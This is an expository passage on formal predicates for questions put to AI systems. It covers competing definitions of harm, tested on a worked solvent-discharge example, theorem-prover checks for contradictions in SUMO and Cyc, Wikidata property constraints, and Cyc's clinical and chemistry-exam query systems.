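Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a third definition, partly because the counterfactual one gives strange answers when there is a backup cause. In outline, the discharge harmed Ana if both of these hold:

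1. Her actual outcome is worse than a default, a level of well-being that the person building the model sets as normal for the situation.
2. The discharge, rather than no discharge, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The paper takes its definition of "caused" in the second condition from Halpern. To test whether the discharge caused Ana's illness, you imagine that the discharge never happened, and you may hold some other facts fixed as they really were. If Ana stays healthy under some choice of fixed facts, the discharge was a cause.

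The definitions disagree in this case. On 3 April the factory's solvent reaches the village's water supply. Ana drinks it and suffers permanent liver damage. On 8 April the village notices that people are ill and closes its river intake. On 10 April solvent from a second plant upstream arrives but reaches nobody because the intake is closed. Without the factory's discharge, the intake would have stayed open, and Ana would have drunk the second plant's solvent and suffered the same damage a week later.

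In a causal model, each fact is a variable that depends on others. Here the rules are:

```
closed  = discharge
reached = second_spill and not closed
ill     = discharge or reached
```

`reached` means the second plant's solvent got to Ana, and `ill` means she has liver damage at the end of 2025. The second spill happens in every row below.

| Situation | Discharge | Closed | Reached | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
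| What happened | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Without the discharge | no | no | yes | yes |
| Without the discharge, `reached` held at "no" | no | no | no | no |

The before-and-after definition gives "yes", because Ana was healthy in March and had liver damage in December. The counterfactual definition compares the first two rows and gives "no", because she ends the year ill in both. The causal definition gives "yes", because the third row shows that the discharge caused her illness, and liver damage is worse than ordinary health, the natural default.

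The counterfactual answer also depends on how the model describes the outcome. If `ill` recorded the number of days Ana was ill, the answer would be "yes", because she would have been slightly better off without the discharge. But the discharge would then account for only one week of a lifetime of illness, so either version would help the company's defence.

Suppose investigators are sure of everything except the second spill, which they think is 70 per cent likely. The probability that the discharge harmed Ana is then 1 under the causal and before-and-after definitions, but 0.3 under the counterfactual one, because without the discharge she would have stayed healthy only if there had been no second spill. A perfectly calibrated Predictor could give either answer, depending on the definition attached to `harms`.

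The causal definition isn't neutral, because its result depends on the choice of default. Imagine a fisherman who earns 60,000 dollars in 2025 and would have earned 80,000 without the discharge. If the default is 50,000, an average year for fishermen on that river, the discharge didn't harm him under the causal definition. If the default is the 80,000 he earned last year, it did. Under the counterfactual definition, the discharge harmed him in both cases. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern have good reasons to include a default, since without one, somebody who decides not to give you a present has harmed you. But people who disagreed about `harms` will disagree about the default, and whoever sets it has a lot of influence over the answer.

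Scientist AI's proposed safeguard already makes one of these choices. It compares the risk of harm with and without releasing an answer, which is close to the counterfactual test. If a user could easily get the same dangerous instructions elsewhere, releasing them adds little to the probability of harm, and the safeguard may allow it. That could be the right policy, since a refusal would do little to protect anyone. Someone who holds the causal view could still say that the system helped cause the harm. The designers would have to choose between these views even if every question were in plain English.

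### Whether an open dispute is better than a hidden one

The usual defence of formal vocabularies is that they expose such disagreements. In free text, the company can say "the discharge harmed nobody" and the residents can say that it did, without either side explaining what it means by "harmed". With separate predicates, perhaps `leftWorseOff`, `worseThanWithout` and `causedHarm`, each side has to choose one. They may then find that they agree about the river, the intake and the second plant, and disagree only about whether a backup cause excuses anybody, which more water samples won't settle.

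The defence is a good one, but it needs the vocabulary to contain more than one predicate for a disputed concept. A single `harms` predicate with one approved definition hides the dispute better than English does, because an answer of 0.3 looks precise and few readers will look up the definition. Wikidata's "sex or gender" property hides a dispute differently, by using a label broad enough to please everybody.

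An open procedure doesn't guarantee that people will use it, either. Koutsiana and colleagues cite earlier work which found that 95 per cent of Wikidata's items had only one editor, and that 24 per cent of its properties had any discussion on their talk pages. Some of the undiscussed properties must be uncontroversial, such as library catalogue numbers. But editors who understand a property differently can each go on using it in their own way without anyone noticing the disagreement.

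A small project could adapt Wikidata's procedure. Proposers already have to give examples, but these are usually easy ones, like a mammal reproducing sexually. Anyone who proposes a predicate for harm should also have to supply cases like Ana's, where plausible definitions give different answers, and record the intended answer for each. Two people who both accept the wording "worse off because of the discharge" might then discover that they mean different things by it. The procedure should also say what happens when nobody agrees. Wikidata keeps the old property, but a question vocabulary should instead have a predicate for each reading and leave the plain word out, as long as there are only a few readings.

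Careful English could state the same distinctions, but people writing in English can also skip the choice and ask whether the discharge harmed Ana. A vocabulary without a plain `harms` doesn't let them skip it. This will annoy everyone who thinks the word's meaning is obvious, and they will keep pushing to add it back.

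## Checking for contradictions and misuse

People who agree on what their predicates mean can still write axioms that contradict each other, or use a predicate for something it doesn't cover. SUMO's builders use theorem provers to look for contradictions, and Wikidata publishes automatic reports of properties that editors seem to have misused. Both methods catch many mistakes, but neither can show that it has caught them all.

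### What one contradiction does

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the data on the factory include both "the village closed its water intake" and "the village didn't close its water intake". An "or" statement is true if either half is true, so the first statement implies "the village closed its intake or the discharge harmed nobody". The second statement rules out the first half of that, so the discharge must have harmed nobody. The same steps would prove that it harmed everybody.

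Most theorem provers work by refutation. They add the negation of a statement to the axioms and combine formulas until they reach a contradiction. Normally this means the negation was false, so the statement is true. If the axioms already contradict each other, however, the prover can reach a contradiction without using the negation. Pease and Schulz explain in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* (2022) that the two cases are easy to tell apart because the prover can print its proof. A proof that never uses the negated statement doesn't show that the statement is true, but it exposes a mistake in the axioms.

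Contradictory axioms would also ruin any test of a trained model's answers. A program could derive from them that a certain truth implies an impossibility. The test would then require a probability of 1 to be no greater than a probability of 0, so every model would fail.

### How a prover searches SUMO

A prover can check SUMO for contradictions by trying to prove "false" from the axioms, but this rarely works on the whole ontology because there are too many formulas to combine. In a competition that began using large theories in 2009, some provers found no contradictions when checking a full theory but did find them when answering an ordinary question, because the question narrowed their search to a small group of related axioms.

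*Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for finding contradictions by checking subsets of a knowledge base. The program picks a symbol, takes axioms that contain it, and adds the axioms that define the other symbols in them. It assumes that an axiom defines the rarest symbol it contains, since rare terms usually get their meaning from common ones. It keeps adding definitions until it finds no new axioms or reaches a size limit, then runs a theorem prover on the subset for a few seconds. Any contradiction in the subset is also a contradiction in the full knowledge base.

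Researchers tested 48,600 subsets of SUMO's 2010 release for contradictions, giving a theorem prover three seconds for each. The prover found 653 subsets contradictory and 6,566 consistent, and ran out of time on the other 85 per cent. All 653 contradictions depended on one axiom, which defined the union of two classes. The researchers thought the axiom was wrong because it used `instance`, which links a thing to its class, where it needed `member`. After they removed the axiom, the prover found no more contradictions.

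The printed axiom has another flaw. In outline, it defines U as the union of A and B exactly when "if U, A and B are all classes, then U has the right contents". Ana isn't a class, so for her the "if" part fails, the whole condition counts as true, and she is the union of any two classes. The same is true of the river, so the axiom makes Ana and the river the same thing. Replacing `instance` with `member` wouldn't fix this. The flaw may come from the translation into first-order logic, which adds conditions about types.

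### From a storm to the United Nations

Pease and Schulz followed one contradiction from the axioms to a repair. Translating SUMO for the provers produced 2,094,675 formulas, many times more than people had written, partly because the translation copies each general rule about relations for many particular ones. They generated 45,387 subsets and ran the prover Vampire on them for more than a day. In one subset it found a contradiction with a 120-step proof, which used these claims:

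1. Cyclonic storms are a natural hazard in the Southern Ocean, so at least one has existed.
2. A cyclonic storm is a weather system, and every weather system has an air stream.
3. An air stream is a region, and every region has something physical located in it.
4. Anything located in an air stream is a gas.
5. Only substances can be gases, and the United Nations is a collection, not a substance.

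Each claim looks reasonable on a quick read, and the claims come from different parts of SUMO. The remaining contradictions are typically like this, because provers find the short ones early. Better provers still find a few more contradictions each year.

According to Pease and Schulz, the contradiction arises because the thing in the air stream could be the United Nations, which SUMO counts as physical. But "could be" isn't enough for a contradiction. The missing step seems to be in the rule behind claim 4, as they print it:

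```
(=>
  (and
    (instance ?AS AirStream)
    (located ?AIR ?AS))
  (attribute ?AR Gas))
```

The rule's condition is about `?AIR`, but its conclusion is about `?AR`. In SUMO, a variable without a quantifier means "every", so the rule means that if anything is located in an air stream, everything is a gas, including the United Nations. If the misspelling is in SUMO and not only in the paper, it explains the whole proof.

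To find the faulty axiom, Pease and Schulz used a program that removes axioms from the proof one at a time and tries to derive the contradiction again. The contradiction didn't depend on the United Nations, because any other collection, such as the United States Minor Outlying Islands, could take its place. The Southern Ocean was also incidental, but the program couldn't show this because no other statement in SUMO implied that an air stream exists.

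They repaired the rule by replacing `located` with `part`. A bird can be located in an air stream without being a gas, but it isn't part of the air stream. After this change, Vampire and another prover, E, no longer found the contradiction. But if the misspelled variable `?AR` is in SUMO itself, the new rule still implies that everything is a gas as soon as an air stream has a part. Checking for variables that occur only once in a formula would catch the misspelling.

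Deleting the rule would also have removed the contradiction, but then SUMO might no longer imply that the air in an air stream is a gas. An ontology with no axioms is consistent but can't answer any questions. SUMO's editors therefore keep about 50 test questions, which show when a repair has removed something needed to answer them.

### Why finding nothing proves little

If a set of first-order axioms is contradictory, a prover with unlimited time and memory will eventually find the contradiction. If the set is consistent, the prover may run forever. So if a prover is still running after a day without finding a contradiction, the axioms could be either contradictory or consistent.

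Proving consistency usually means constructing a model, an imaginary world in which all the axioms are true. Programs can do this for small sets of axioms, but Pease and Schulz say that SUMO is far too large. Showing that many subsets are consistent does little to show that the whole set is, because statements that are each consistent alone, such as "The village closed its intake" and "The village didn't close its intake", can contradict each other.

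First-order provers also can't check SUMO's statements about beliefs, which are part of the higher-order content that translation loses, as Pease notes in *Converting the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology to Typed First-order Form* (2023). Even provers that accept such statements can draw false conclusions from them. Benzmüller and Pease, in *Higher-Order Aspects and Context in SUMO* (2012), warn that SUMO's treatment of belief and time partly conflicts with classical logic. In classical logic a formula's value is just true or false, so a prover can swap one true formula for another. If the company correctly believes that its plant opened in 1990, the prover may conclude that the company believes every other truth, including that its solvent made Ana ill.

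Two groups have rebuilt large parts of SUMO to make it easier to check. Adimen-SUMO, by Álvez, Lucio and Rigau, is a first-order version of 88 per cent of SUMO, which they debugged with theorem provers. They repaired incorrect axioms, redundant ones, and axioms that didn't have the consequences their writers expected. Searching for contradictions wouldn't reveal that last kind, since an axiom that implies too little doesn't contradict anything. They also found a design problem that kept first-order provers from using SUMO properly, and changed their translation to get around it.

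In *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory*, Brown, Pease and Urban (2023) converted a larger part of SUMO's language into set theory. An instance of a class becomes a member of a set, and a subclass becomes a subset. The translation keeps rules about relations in general, which earlier ones replaced with a limited number of copies, but it still leaves out time, necessity and probability. They proved 23 queries in a system where a person guides the proof and the computer checks each step. The best of five automatic provers solved 77 per cent of the 4,880 smaller problems within these proofs, with a minute for each.

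One of their queries shows how adding data can cause a contradiction. SUMO has an axiom that nothing uses itself. Suppose somebody adds the plausible rule that employing a person is a way of using them. The axioms stay consistent until someone enters a self-employed person, who then uses themselves. The earlier translations couldn't answer this kind of query because they copied the general rule about relations only for pairs of relations that SUMO already linked.

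Limiting the axioms used to test answers to two simple forms, "every A is a B" and "no A is a B", also avoids much of this difficulty. These axioms alone can't contradict each other, because they would all be true if every category were empty. But they can imply that a particular category can never have members. If every plume is an object, every plume is a process, and no object is a process, then there are no plumes, and a program using these axioms would require a model to give zero probability to a plume existing. A program can find such categories by listing everything above each one and checking whether any two exclude each other. SUMO's editing software already does a similar check.

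### Consistency only within a context

Lenat gave up on making all of Cyc consistent, so each microtheory needs to be consistent only with itself and whatever it inherits. If the company's account of the discharge and the residents' account are in separate microtheories, they can contradict each other without letting a program prove nonsense from either one.

However, nobody learns about the disagreement unless they look for it. If the company's context contains "no solvent left the plant" and the clinic's contains "Ana drank the plant's solvent", each context passes its own check. An investigator who needs both sets of records has to create a context that inherits from both, and the contradiction appears there, perhaps years after people entered the facts. Testing every pair in advance isn't practical, since 10,000 contexts make about 50 million pairs, and some contradictions appear only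 when three contexts are combined.

Contexts don't prevent ordinary mistakes either. Schulz and colleagues found two contradictions in a fragment of OpenCyc. One contradiction came from seven axioms, including one that treated any temporally uniform kind of thing, such as scraping, as a type of geographical subregion. A mistake like this in `BaseKB` would reach every context in Cyc.

A project with only a few named contexts can check every combination that people will use. For disputed evidence, it is probably better to store who said what, as Scientist AI's training data would. The company's claim and the clinic's record can then both be stored without contradiction, and a program can search for pairs of sources that disagree.

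### Wikidata's property constraints

Wikidata checks its data with property constraints rather than a theorem prover. Editors attach the constraints to a property, and software lists the statements that break them. In *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL* (2024), Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues counted 32 types of constraint and estimated that 99 per cent of properties have at least one.

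*Formalizing Property Constraints in Wikidata* (Ferranti, Polleres and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of *FIFA player ID*, the number that football's governing body assigns to a player. Under the constraint, anyone with this property should also have a footballing occupation, such as association football player or manager. In March 2022 Neymar met the constraint, but Thiago Neves didn't, because his occupation was listed as "Sport Club do Recife", a football club. If the rule had been an axiom instead, a program would have inferred that Neves had a footballing occupation, and the error could have gone unnoticed.

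Wikidata treats constraints as hints and saves statements that break them. When a statement is right and the constraint is too narrow, editors can list the item as an exception. A hard rule would block true statements about unusual cases, and people would probably enter something false to get past it.

A program counts violations by searching for a pattern. For *FIFA player ID*, the pattern is an item with that property and no occupation from the approved list. The results depend on choices that Wikidata doesn't fully specify, because its official definitions are in prose and the code behind its violation reports isn't public. The reports also limit how many violations they display. One mistake can count more than once. For example, if a typo gives two people the same supposedly unique ID, both statements count as violations.

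*Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) compared violations of 13 types of constraint in copies of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023. The total rose from about 21 million to 193 million, even though about 14 million of the original violations disappeared. Wikidata grew in those years, but the paper found that most new violations came from new constraints. A new requirement to give the language of web pages created over 1.8 million violations.

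For the violations that disappeared, the researchers worked out which changes to the data or the rule could have fixed them:

| Rule | Most common change to the data | Most common change to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| If A is related to B, B must be related to A | Deleted the statement (95%) | Almost none |
| A statement needs its inverse on the other item | Added the inverse (81%) | Marked the rule as deprecated (28%) |
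| The value's own item needs a certain statement | Added that statement (85%) | Changed the accepted values (62%) |
| The statement needs a certain qualifier | Deleted the statement (22%) | Stopped requiring the qualifier (66%) |
| The property should have only one value | Deleted the statement (24%) | Deleted the rule (73%) |
| The property shouldn't appear with another | Deleted the statement (17%) | Removed what the rule forbade (80%) |

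The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because editors sometimes changed both the data and the rule. They are also shares of violations rather than of editors' decisions, so one edit can have a large effect. Removing one required qualifier, *point in time*, from the rule for *position held* cleared 375,000 violations. Comparing two copies can't show whether that was a considered decision or a way to shorten the list of violations.

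A falling violation count is therefore weak evidence that the data have improved. Changes to which occupations Wikidata accepts for a film's cast members cleared 396,000 violations, but the cast member property also gained 863,000 new ones. Someone who runs a question vocabulary should count violations against a fixed copy of the rules as well as the current ones, so that deleting a rule doesn't look like correcting the data.

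### Confusing a class with an instance

People easily mix up Wikidata's *instance of* and *subclass of* properties. *Instance of* links a particular thing to its class, such as Rosario to "big city". *Subclass of* links a class to a broader class, such as "big city" to "city", because every big city is a city. Only *subclass of* can form a chain of any length.

Suppose the factory had two discharges of solvent and two of hot water. "Solvent discharge" and "hot water discharge" should both be subclasses of "discharge". To count the discharges, a query follows one *instance of* link and then any number of *subclass of* links:

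`?event wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:X_Discharge`

The query finds all four discharges. If someone enters "solvent discharge" as an *instance* of "discharge", the query still finds the two discharges of hot water, but it counts "solvent discharge" itself as an event and misses the two real discharges of solvent. The resulting count of three looks plausible, and a query about whether any discharge made people ill will also miss the two solvent discharges.

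Wikidata's constraints catch some of these mistakes, because many properties require the item or its value to belong to a certain class. In the 2025 study, violations of the rule for items rose from 3.1 million in 2019 to 34.3 million in 2023, and violations of the rule for values rose from 636,000 to 27.6 million. These totals don't measure the confusion directly, because an item also fails if nobody has entered its class. For both rules, over a third of the repairs added a *subclass of* link, so many of the mistakes were in the class hierarchy and not in the statement itself.

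Some Wikidata constraints don't catch confusion between classes and instances. The constraint on *place of birth* accepts either an instance or a subclass of a location. "Big city" is a subclass of "geographic location", so an editor could enter it as Lionel Messi's birthplace without violating the constraint. In SUMO, nothing can be both a class and a physical thing, so a prover can detect when someone enters a kind of discharge as if it were a particular event, provided its search reaches the right axioms.

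### Formulas that pass every check

Language models can now write SUMO formulas much faster than people can read them. *Formalizing Natural Language* (Thompson, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to replace metaphors in policy documents, simplify the sentences and translate them into SUMO formulas. The system then adds the formulas to SUMO and uses Vampire to check for contradictions they introduce.

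Their translation model was trained on about 12 million computer-generated sentences paired with formulas. Models like this tend to invent terms, such as `BatAnimal` where SUMO has `BatMammal`. In *Decoupling Formal and Natural Language Token Embeddings in Fine-Tuned Models* (2025), the same group replaced each SUMO term with five random letters during training, so that `Historian` became `AJOFN` and the model couldn't confuse it with the English word. On 100 test sentences, the share of formulas with valid grammar and only real SUMO terms rose from 7 or 8 per cent to between 61 and 70 per cent, depending on the model. The models, T5 and Flan-T5, are much weaker than current ones, which would probably invent fewer terms.

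Valid grammar and real terms don't guarantee the right meaning. The paper translates "The historian is not awake right now" into a formula that, in simpler notation, amounts to this:

`not (for some h: Historian(h) and awakeNow(h))`

The formula means that no historian anywhere is awake. Vampire would report a contradiction only if the data included a historian who was awake. If a model translated a clinic's note that "the resident is not ill" in the same way, the formula would mean that no resident anywhere is ill. It would then imply that the factory had made no resident ill, even though the note describes only one person.

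Provers can't detect a misleading name either. If someone replaced `harms` with `benefits` in every axiom and every fact, each proof would still work. Suppose the only axioms about `harms` are that the cause comes before the effect and that the victim is a living thing. Both are also true of benefits, so someone could record every effect on the residents under `harms`, good or bad, without ever causing a contradiction. An axiom that harm leaves the victim worse off would help only where the data also record how well off people are.

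People can catch some of these mistakes by translating the formula back into English. Someone who hasn't seen the original sentence writes down what the formula means, and another person compares the translation with the original. In the historian example, the translator would write "No historian is awake right now", and the mistake would be obvious.

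## Writing queries and finding out why answers fail

Translating a formula back into English also helps people who are asking questions by showing them what the program is about to look up. Cycorp included this step in two query systems that it has described in detail: the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, and the Semantic Research Assistant, which it began developing with the Cleveland Clinic in 2007. The second system searched the hospital's records of heart patients.

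### From an English question to an answer

The Terrorism Knowledge Base had over 200,000 assertions about terrorists, their groups and their attacks. When a user asked which terrorists were capable of learning to make which biological agents, the answers included Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Cyc could display its reasoning with an answer, including steps that a person would skip. In an example from the course slides *Using natural language to access to data*, the reasoning includes the step that an embassy is a type of government building.

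*Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes almost the same method in the clinic's system. Before that system, a doctor with a question about past patients had to explain it to a colleague, who asked for clarification (how long ago is "recently"?) and passed it on to a database specialist. In email logs of 900 such queries, an answer took about a month on average.

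Suppose a doctor wanted to find patients whose echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, showed a low ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that a chamber of the heart pumps out with each beat. The new system handled a question like this in four steps:

1. The program found the words that matched Cyc concepts, such as "echocardiogram", and dropped meanings that were unlikely in a heart clinic.
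2. It proposed fragments of a query and displayed them in English with blanks, as in "the patient ID is ___". The doctor selected the ones that belonged to the question.
3. It combined these fragments into one query, which the doctor could read in English and edit.
4. It translated the query for the clinic's databases, combined the results and listed the answers. The doctor could click on an answer to see the reasoning behind it.

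Combining the fragments was the hardest step. Here are two of them in CycL, slightly simplified:

```
(isa ?SCAN Echocardiogram)
(patientTreated ?SCAN ?PATIENT)

(cCFLeftVentricleEjectionFraction ?X ?Y)
(patientTreated ?X ?W)
```

The program had to work out which variables referred to the same thing. In the second fragment, `?X` is a medical evaluation, `?Y` is its result and `?W` is a patient. Under Cyc's axioms, nothing can be both an event and a physical object, so `?X` can't be the patient and `?W` can't be the scan. `?Y` can't be the patient or the scan either. That leaves `?X` matched with `?SCAN` and `?W` with `?PATIENT`, so the combined query is for the ejection fraction from that patient's scan. Lenat and colleagues found that surprisingly often only one combination made sense.

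The program also relied on rules of thumb. If two fragments mentioned "a surgery" and "a valve repair", it assumed they were separate events, because a person who meant the same event would normally use the same description. For the factory, this rule would treat "the discharge" and "the solvent discharge" as separate events. The query could then match a harmless release of solvent with an illness caused by hot water.

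Doctors had trouble with dates in the English versions. "Patients with x less than 30 days after y in 2009" doesn't specify whether x or y happened in 2009, so the system drew both readings on a timeline. In the factory question, "2025" is ambiguous in the same way, and a timeline would make the asker choose a reading. The system also estimated how many answers each part of a query would return, so a doctor who saw far too many or too few could correct the query before running it.

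### What the clinic had to add

By 2010, questions that used to take one to ten weeks took 5 to 50 minutes. Lenat said in a 2019 talk that the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 per cent of Cyc, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries already existed. In the 2010 paper, the figure for new assertions is about 2 per cent of Cyc. Both percentages could be right if Cyc had about 6 million assertions in 2010 and 24 million in 2019.

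Lenat's 95 per cent is a share of the assertions used, so it doesn't show how much work the clinic saved. If the count includes every use, a few general assertions, such as the one separating events from objects, could account for most of the 95 per cent. At ten minutes each, about Cyc's average, 120,000 new assertions would take ten person-years, which is a lot of work for one hospital's heart records even with so much reuse.

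For cardiac catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, the team was adding about 500 concepts and 6,500 assertions. Half of the assertions recorded how doctors refer to the concepts in English. Language models can already recognize most of these synonyms, so a similar project might now need only the other half. The team took its first concepts from a textbook, then added whatever it needed for a sample of real queries.

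Cyc recognised nearly all the terms in heart surgery, but it had concepts for only about 24 per cent of the 126,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in a typical hour. Many of those pages are presumably about celebrities and films, which matter little to a hospital. Still, a system that covers one subject well may recognise few of the words in a question about another.

### Project Halo's chemistry exam

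Lenat and colleagues reported how fast the clinic's system was and how much people used it, but not how often its answers were right. Project Halo, whose results appeared in 2004, did test correctness. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. It then gave their programs 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American high school students take for college credit. The teams came from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and SRI, which worked with Boeing and the University of Texas.

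The teams had 50 sample questions and four months to encode the material. Vulcan then locked the programs on its own servers and released the exam. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages by hand, and a committee checked that the translations didn't add or leave out information. Halo therefore tested the knowledge and the reasoning, while experts did the query writing that the clinic's system was meant to make easy. Three chemistry professors graded 168 question parts, giving separate marks for the answer and the explanation.

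| Team | What it encoded or reused | Time for the exam | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | About 150 chemical laws and 65 terms, plus parts of an existing library | 5 hours | About 70% |
| Ontoprise | 41 concepts, 47 relations and 345 axioms | 2 hours | About 70% |
| Cycorp | 1,000 new concepts and about 14,000 from Cyc | Over 12 hours | Just over 50% |

Most graders gave each system over 40 per cent for correct answers across the whole exam. That is about enough for a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, on which the average student scored 2.82. Cycorp's multiple-choice score was low partly because, when its program couldn't prove any option, it tried to rule out the wrong ones and sometimes answered with several letters, which earned no marks.

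Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others, but the team couldn't show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lenat's 95 per cent, because the two projects measured different things. A program can use thousands of general assertions and still do no better than a smaller system without them. General knowledge may also help mainly with interpreting a doctor's English, and Halo left that step to experts. Ontoprise used only 47 relations, which suggests that a small set can work well for a vocabulary about one subject.

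The graders also disliked Cyc's explanations. They rarely found mistakes in them, but some explanations ran to more than 16 pages and buried the chemistry under trivial steps.

After the exam, the teams tried to classify the cause of every lost mark. They reported three broad problems:

- **Modelling:** The encoded knowledge was wrong, left out an assumption or was at the wrong level of detail.
- **Explanation:** Graders couldn't easily follow how a program had reached its answer.
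- **Scale:** The teams had trouble making their systems fast and reusing existing knowledge.

They also acknowledged, in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, that their classification needed finer and more precise categories.

All three systems did badly on a question about a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid. It asked for the solution's pH, whether the value was acceptable and, if not, why. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's strength constant by its concentration and takes the square root:

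$$[\text{H}^+] \approx \sqrt{K_a C} = \sqrt{1.3\times10^{-10} \times 10^{-5}} \approx 3.6\times10^{-8}$$

This gives a pH of 7.4, which would make the acid solution slightly alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from water, which outnumber those from the phenol in a solution this dilute. Adding water's ion product, $10^{-14}$, under the square root gives a pH of 6.97. A program that has only the shortcut will do the arithmetic correctly and still return the wrong pH, because it has no rule for when the shortcut fails.

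### Missing axioms, near neighbours and mismatched records

The phenol failure is an example of a missing axiom. The vocabulary has every predicate the question needs, but a rule about them is missing. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its staff had entered that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and Cyc applied this to the statue too. Nobody had entered that a statue must keep roughly its original shape.

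Missing axioms can also produce strange suggestions. While working on a scenario for an attack on the Hoover Dam, Cyc proposed a school of 1,000 dolphins carrying explosives. Presumably it had no axiom that ruled out dolphins in a reservoir hundreds of kilometres from the sea.

Sometimes a query uses a predicate or category that is close to the right one but has a different meaning. For example, the links between SUMO and WordNet connect the adjective "homemade" to SUMO's class `Making`, which is a class of processes. A query that relies on this link to find homemade products would look for acts of making instead.

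In other cases the query is correct, but two parts of the system record the same fact differently. A doctor at the clinic might ask for patients with an enlarged left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, when the database has only the chamber's diameter in centimetres. The team wrote rules that count a diameter above 4.2 centimetres as enlarged in men and above 3.8 in women. Another database listed a valve only as "Model9000IDE", so Cyc needed an assertion that every valve of this model is the type the doctor had asked about. Without rules like these, the query returns nothing, even though the clinic has the records.

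### How often each happens in SUMO

Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau (2019), in *Commonsense Reasoning Using WordNet and SUMO*, measured all of these problems. They used a program to turn relations between words in WordNet into test statements for SUMO. For example, WordNet lists smoking as a kind of breathing, so the program wrote a formula meaning "every act of smoking is an act of breathing". A theorem prover then tried to prove each statement and, separately, to disprove it.

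The program produced 16,972 tests, and the researchers examined a random sample of 169 by hand. The prover confirmed 38 per cent of the statements in the sample, refuted 10 per cent and settled nothing about the other 51 per cent. The researchers' hand checks show why:

| Result | What the researchers found | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Words linked to suitable SUMO concepts | 51 |
| Proved | A word linked to the wrong concept | 14 |
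| Refuted | Suitable concepts, but WordNet and SUMO disagreed | 9 |
| Refuted | A word linked to the wrong concept | 8 |
| Neither | SUMO lacked the necessary knowledge | 45 |
| Neither | A word linked to the wrong concept | 36 |
| Neither | SUMO had the knowledge, but the prover ran out of time or memory | 6 |

Wrong concepts affected 58 tests (34 per cent), missing knowledge 45 (27 per cent) and disagreements between the two resources 9 (5 per cent). Because the sample is small, the true share of tests affected by wrong concepts could be anywhere from about 27 to 42 per cent. The tests also used only a few kinds of relation between words, so the proportions could differ for questions people actually ask.

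WordNet and SUMO disagree on some words, including "cloud". WordNet classes a cloud as a physical phenomenon, which SUMO's links map to a natural process. But a cloud can't be a process in SUMO, so the prover refuted a statement that most people would accept.

Anyone who counted only the results would mistake the 14 proofs that used a wrong concept for successes. Of the 111 tests with suitable concepts, only 24 had exact matches. The rest used broader concepts, such as `Making` for the verb "machine", so a question about machining parts would become one about making things in general.

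Results were worst for adjectives. Of the 40 tests based on opposites, which often involve adjectives, 26 had a wrong concept. This matters for a vocabulary about harm, since people will ask whether something is toxic, safe or contaminated.

Every fact the prover used in its 82 proofs and refutations was correct. SUMO usually failed because it lacked a fact or because a word was mapped to the wrong concept. Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy system has to distinguish between failing to prove a statement and proving it false. Álvez and colleagues made this distinction by trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. A program that answers "no" whenever it finds no proof would have rejected half of these statements for lack of evidence.

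### Tracing a failed answer in the factory data

Suppose the CycL version of the factory question finds no victims, and the investigator wants to know why. The clinic's estimates for each part of a query suggest a method, which is to run the conditions separately and count the results:

| Part of the query | Results |
|---|---|
| Discharges by the company | 3 |
| People living downstream | 5,000 |
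| Downstream residents who developed liver disease in 2025 | 15 |
| Illnesses that a discharge caused | 0 |

The query fails at `causes`, so the investigator should first check related predicates. If someone used the looser `causes-Underspecified` to connect a discharge to the illnesses, changing the query to use that predicate will find them. If the clinic and the water company use different identifiers for the same residents, the investigator has to match the records before linking an illness to the water. If neither is the problem, the vocabulary probably lacks an axiom connecting exposure to illness.

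The investigator could add a rule: "If someone drinks the solvent and develops liver disease within a year, the solvent caused it." If all 15 patients drank the water, the query will return all of them. But if about ten of the 15 would have fallen ill anyway, no simple rule can pick out the other five, so writing the right axiom would require answering the scientific question the investigator started with. A system that estimates probabilities, such as Scientist AI's Predictor, doesn't need such a rule. But it would still have trouble with near neighbours, because it can give a good estimate for the wrong question.

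*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes s(CASP), an open-source reasoner that can explain a "no" as well as a "yes". When a query fails, s(CASP) can display a proof of the opposite, including the conditions for which it found no support. In the factory example, that proof would lead the investigator to `causes` without running the parts of the query separately.

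### Letting a language model write the query

Language models can now do much of what the clinic's system did in its first three steps. Tudor and colleagues describe chatbots in which a model translates English into predicates, s(CASP) does the reasoning, and the model turns the result back into English.

Models can also write SPARQL queries for Wikidata, but they may choose the wrong property. Wikidata records specific causes such as lung cancer under *cause of death*, and broad categories such as accident or homicide under *manner of death*. If someone asks how many miners died in accidents, a query for miners whose *cause of death* is "accident" will run without an error. It might even return a few miners whose entries use the wrong property, and a reader could mistake that total for the correct answer.

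The factory query has the same weakness. It uses *has cause*, but Wikidata also has *has immediate cause* and *has contributing factor*. An editor who thinks the discharge worsened somebody's asthma might choose *has contributing factor*, and the query would then miss that person. Paraphrasing the query in English may not help the asker notice the problem, since "the discharge caused the illness" sounds right. Showing the related properties side by side, with their descriptions and the number of results for each, would work better.

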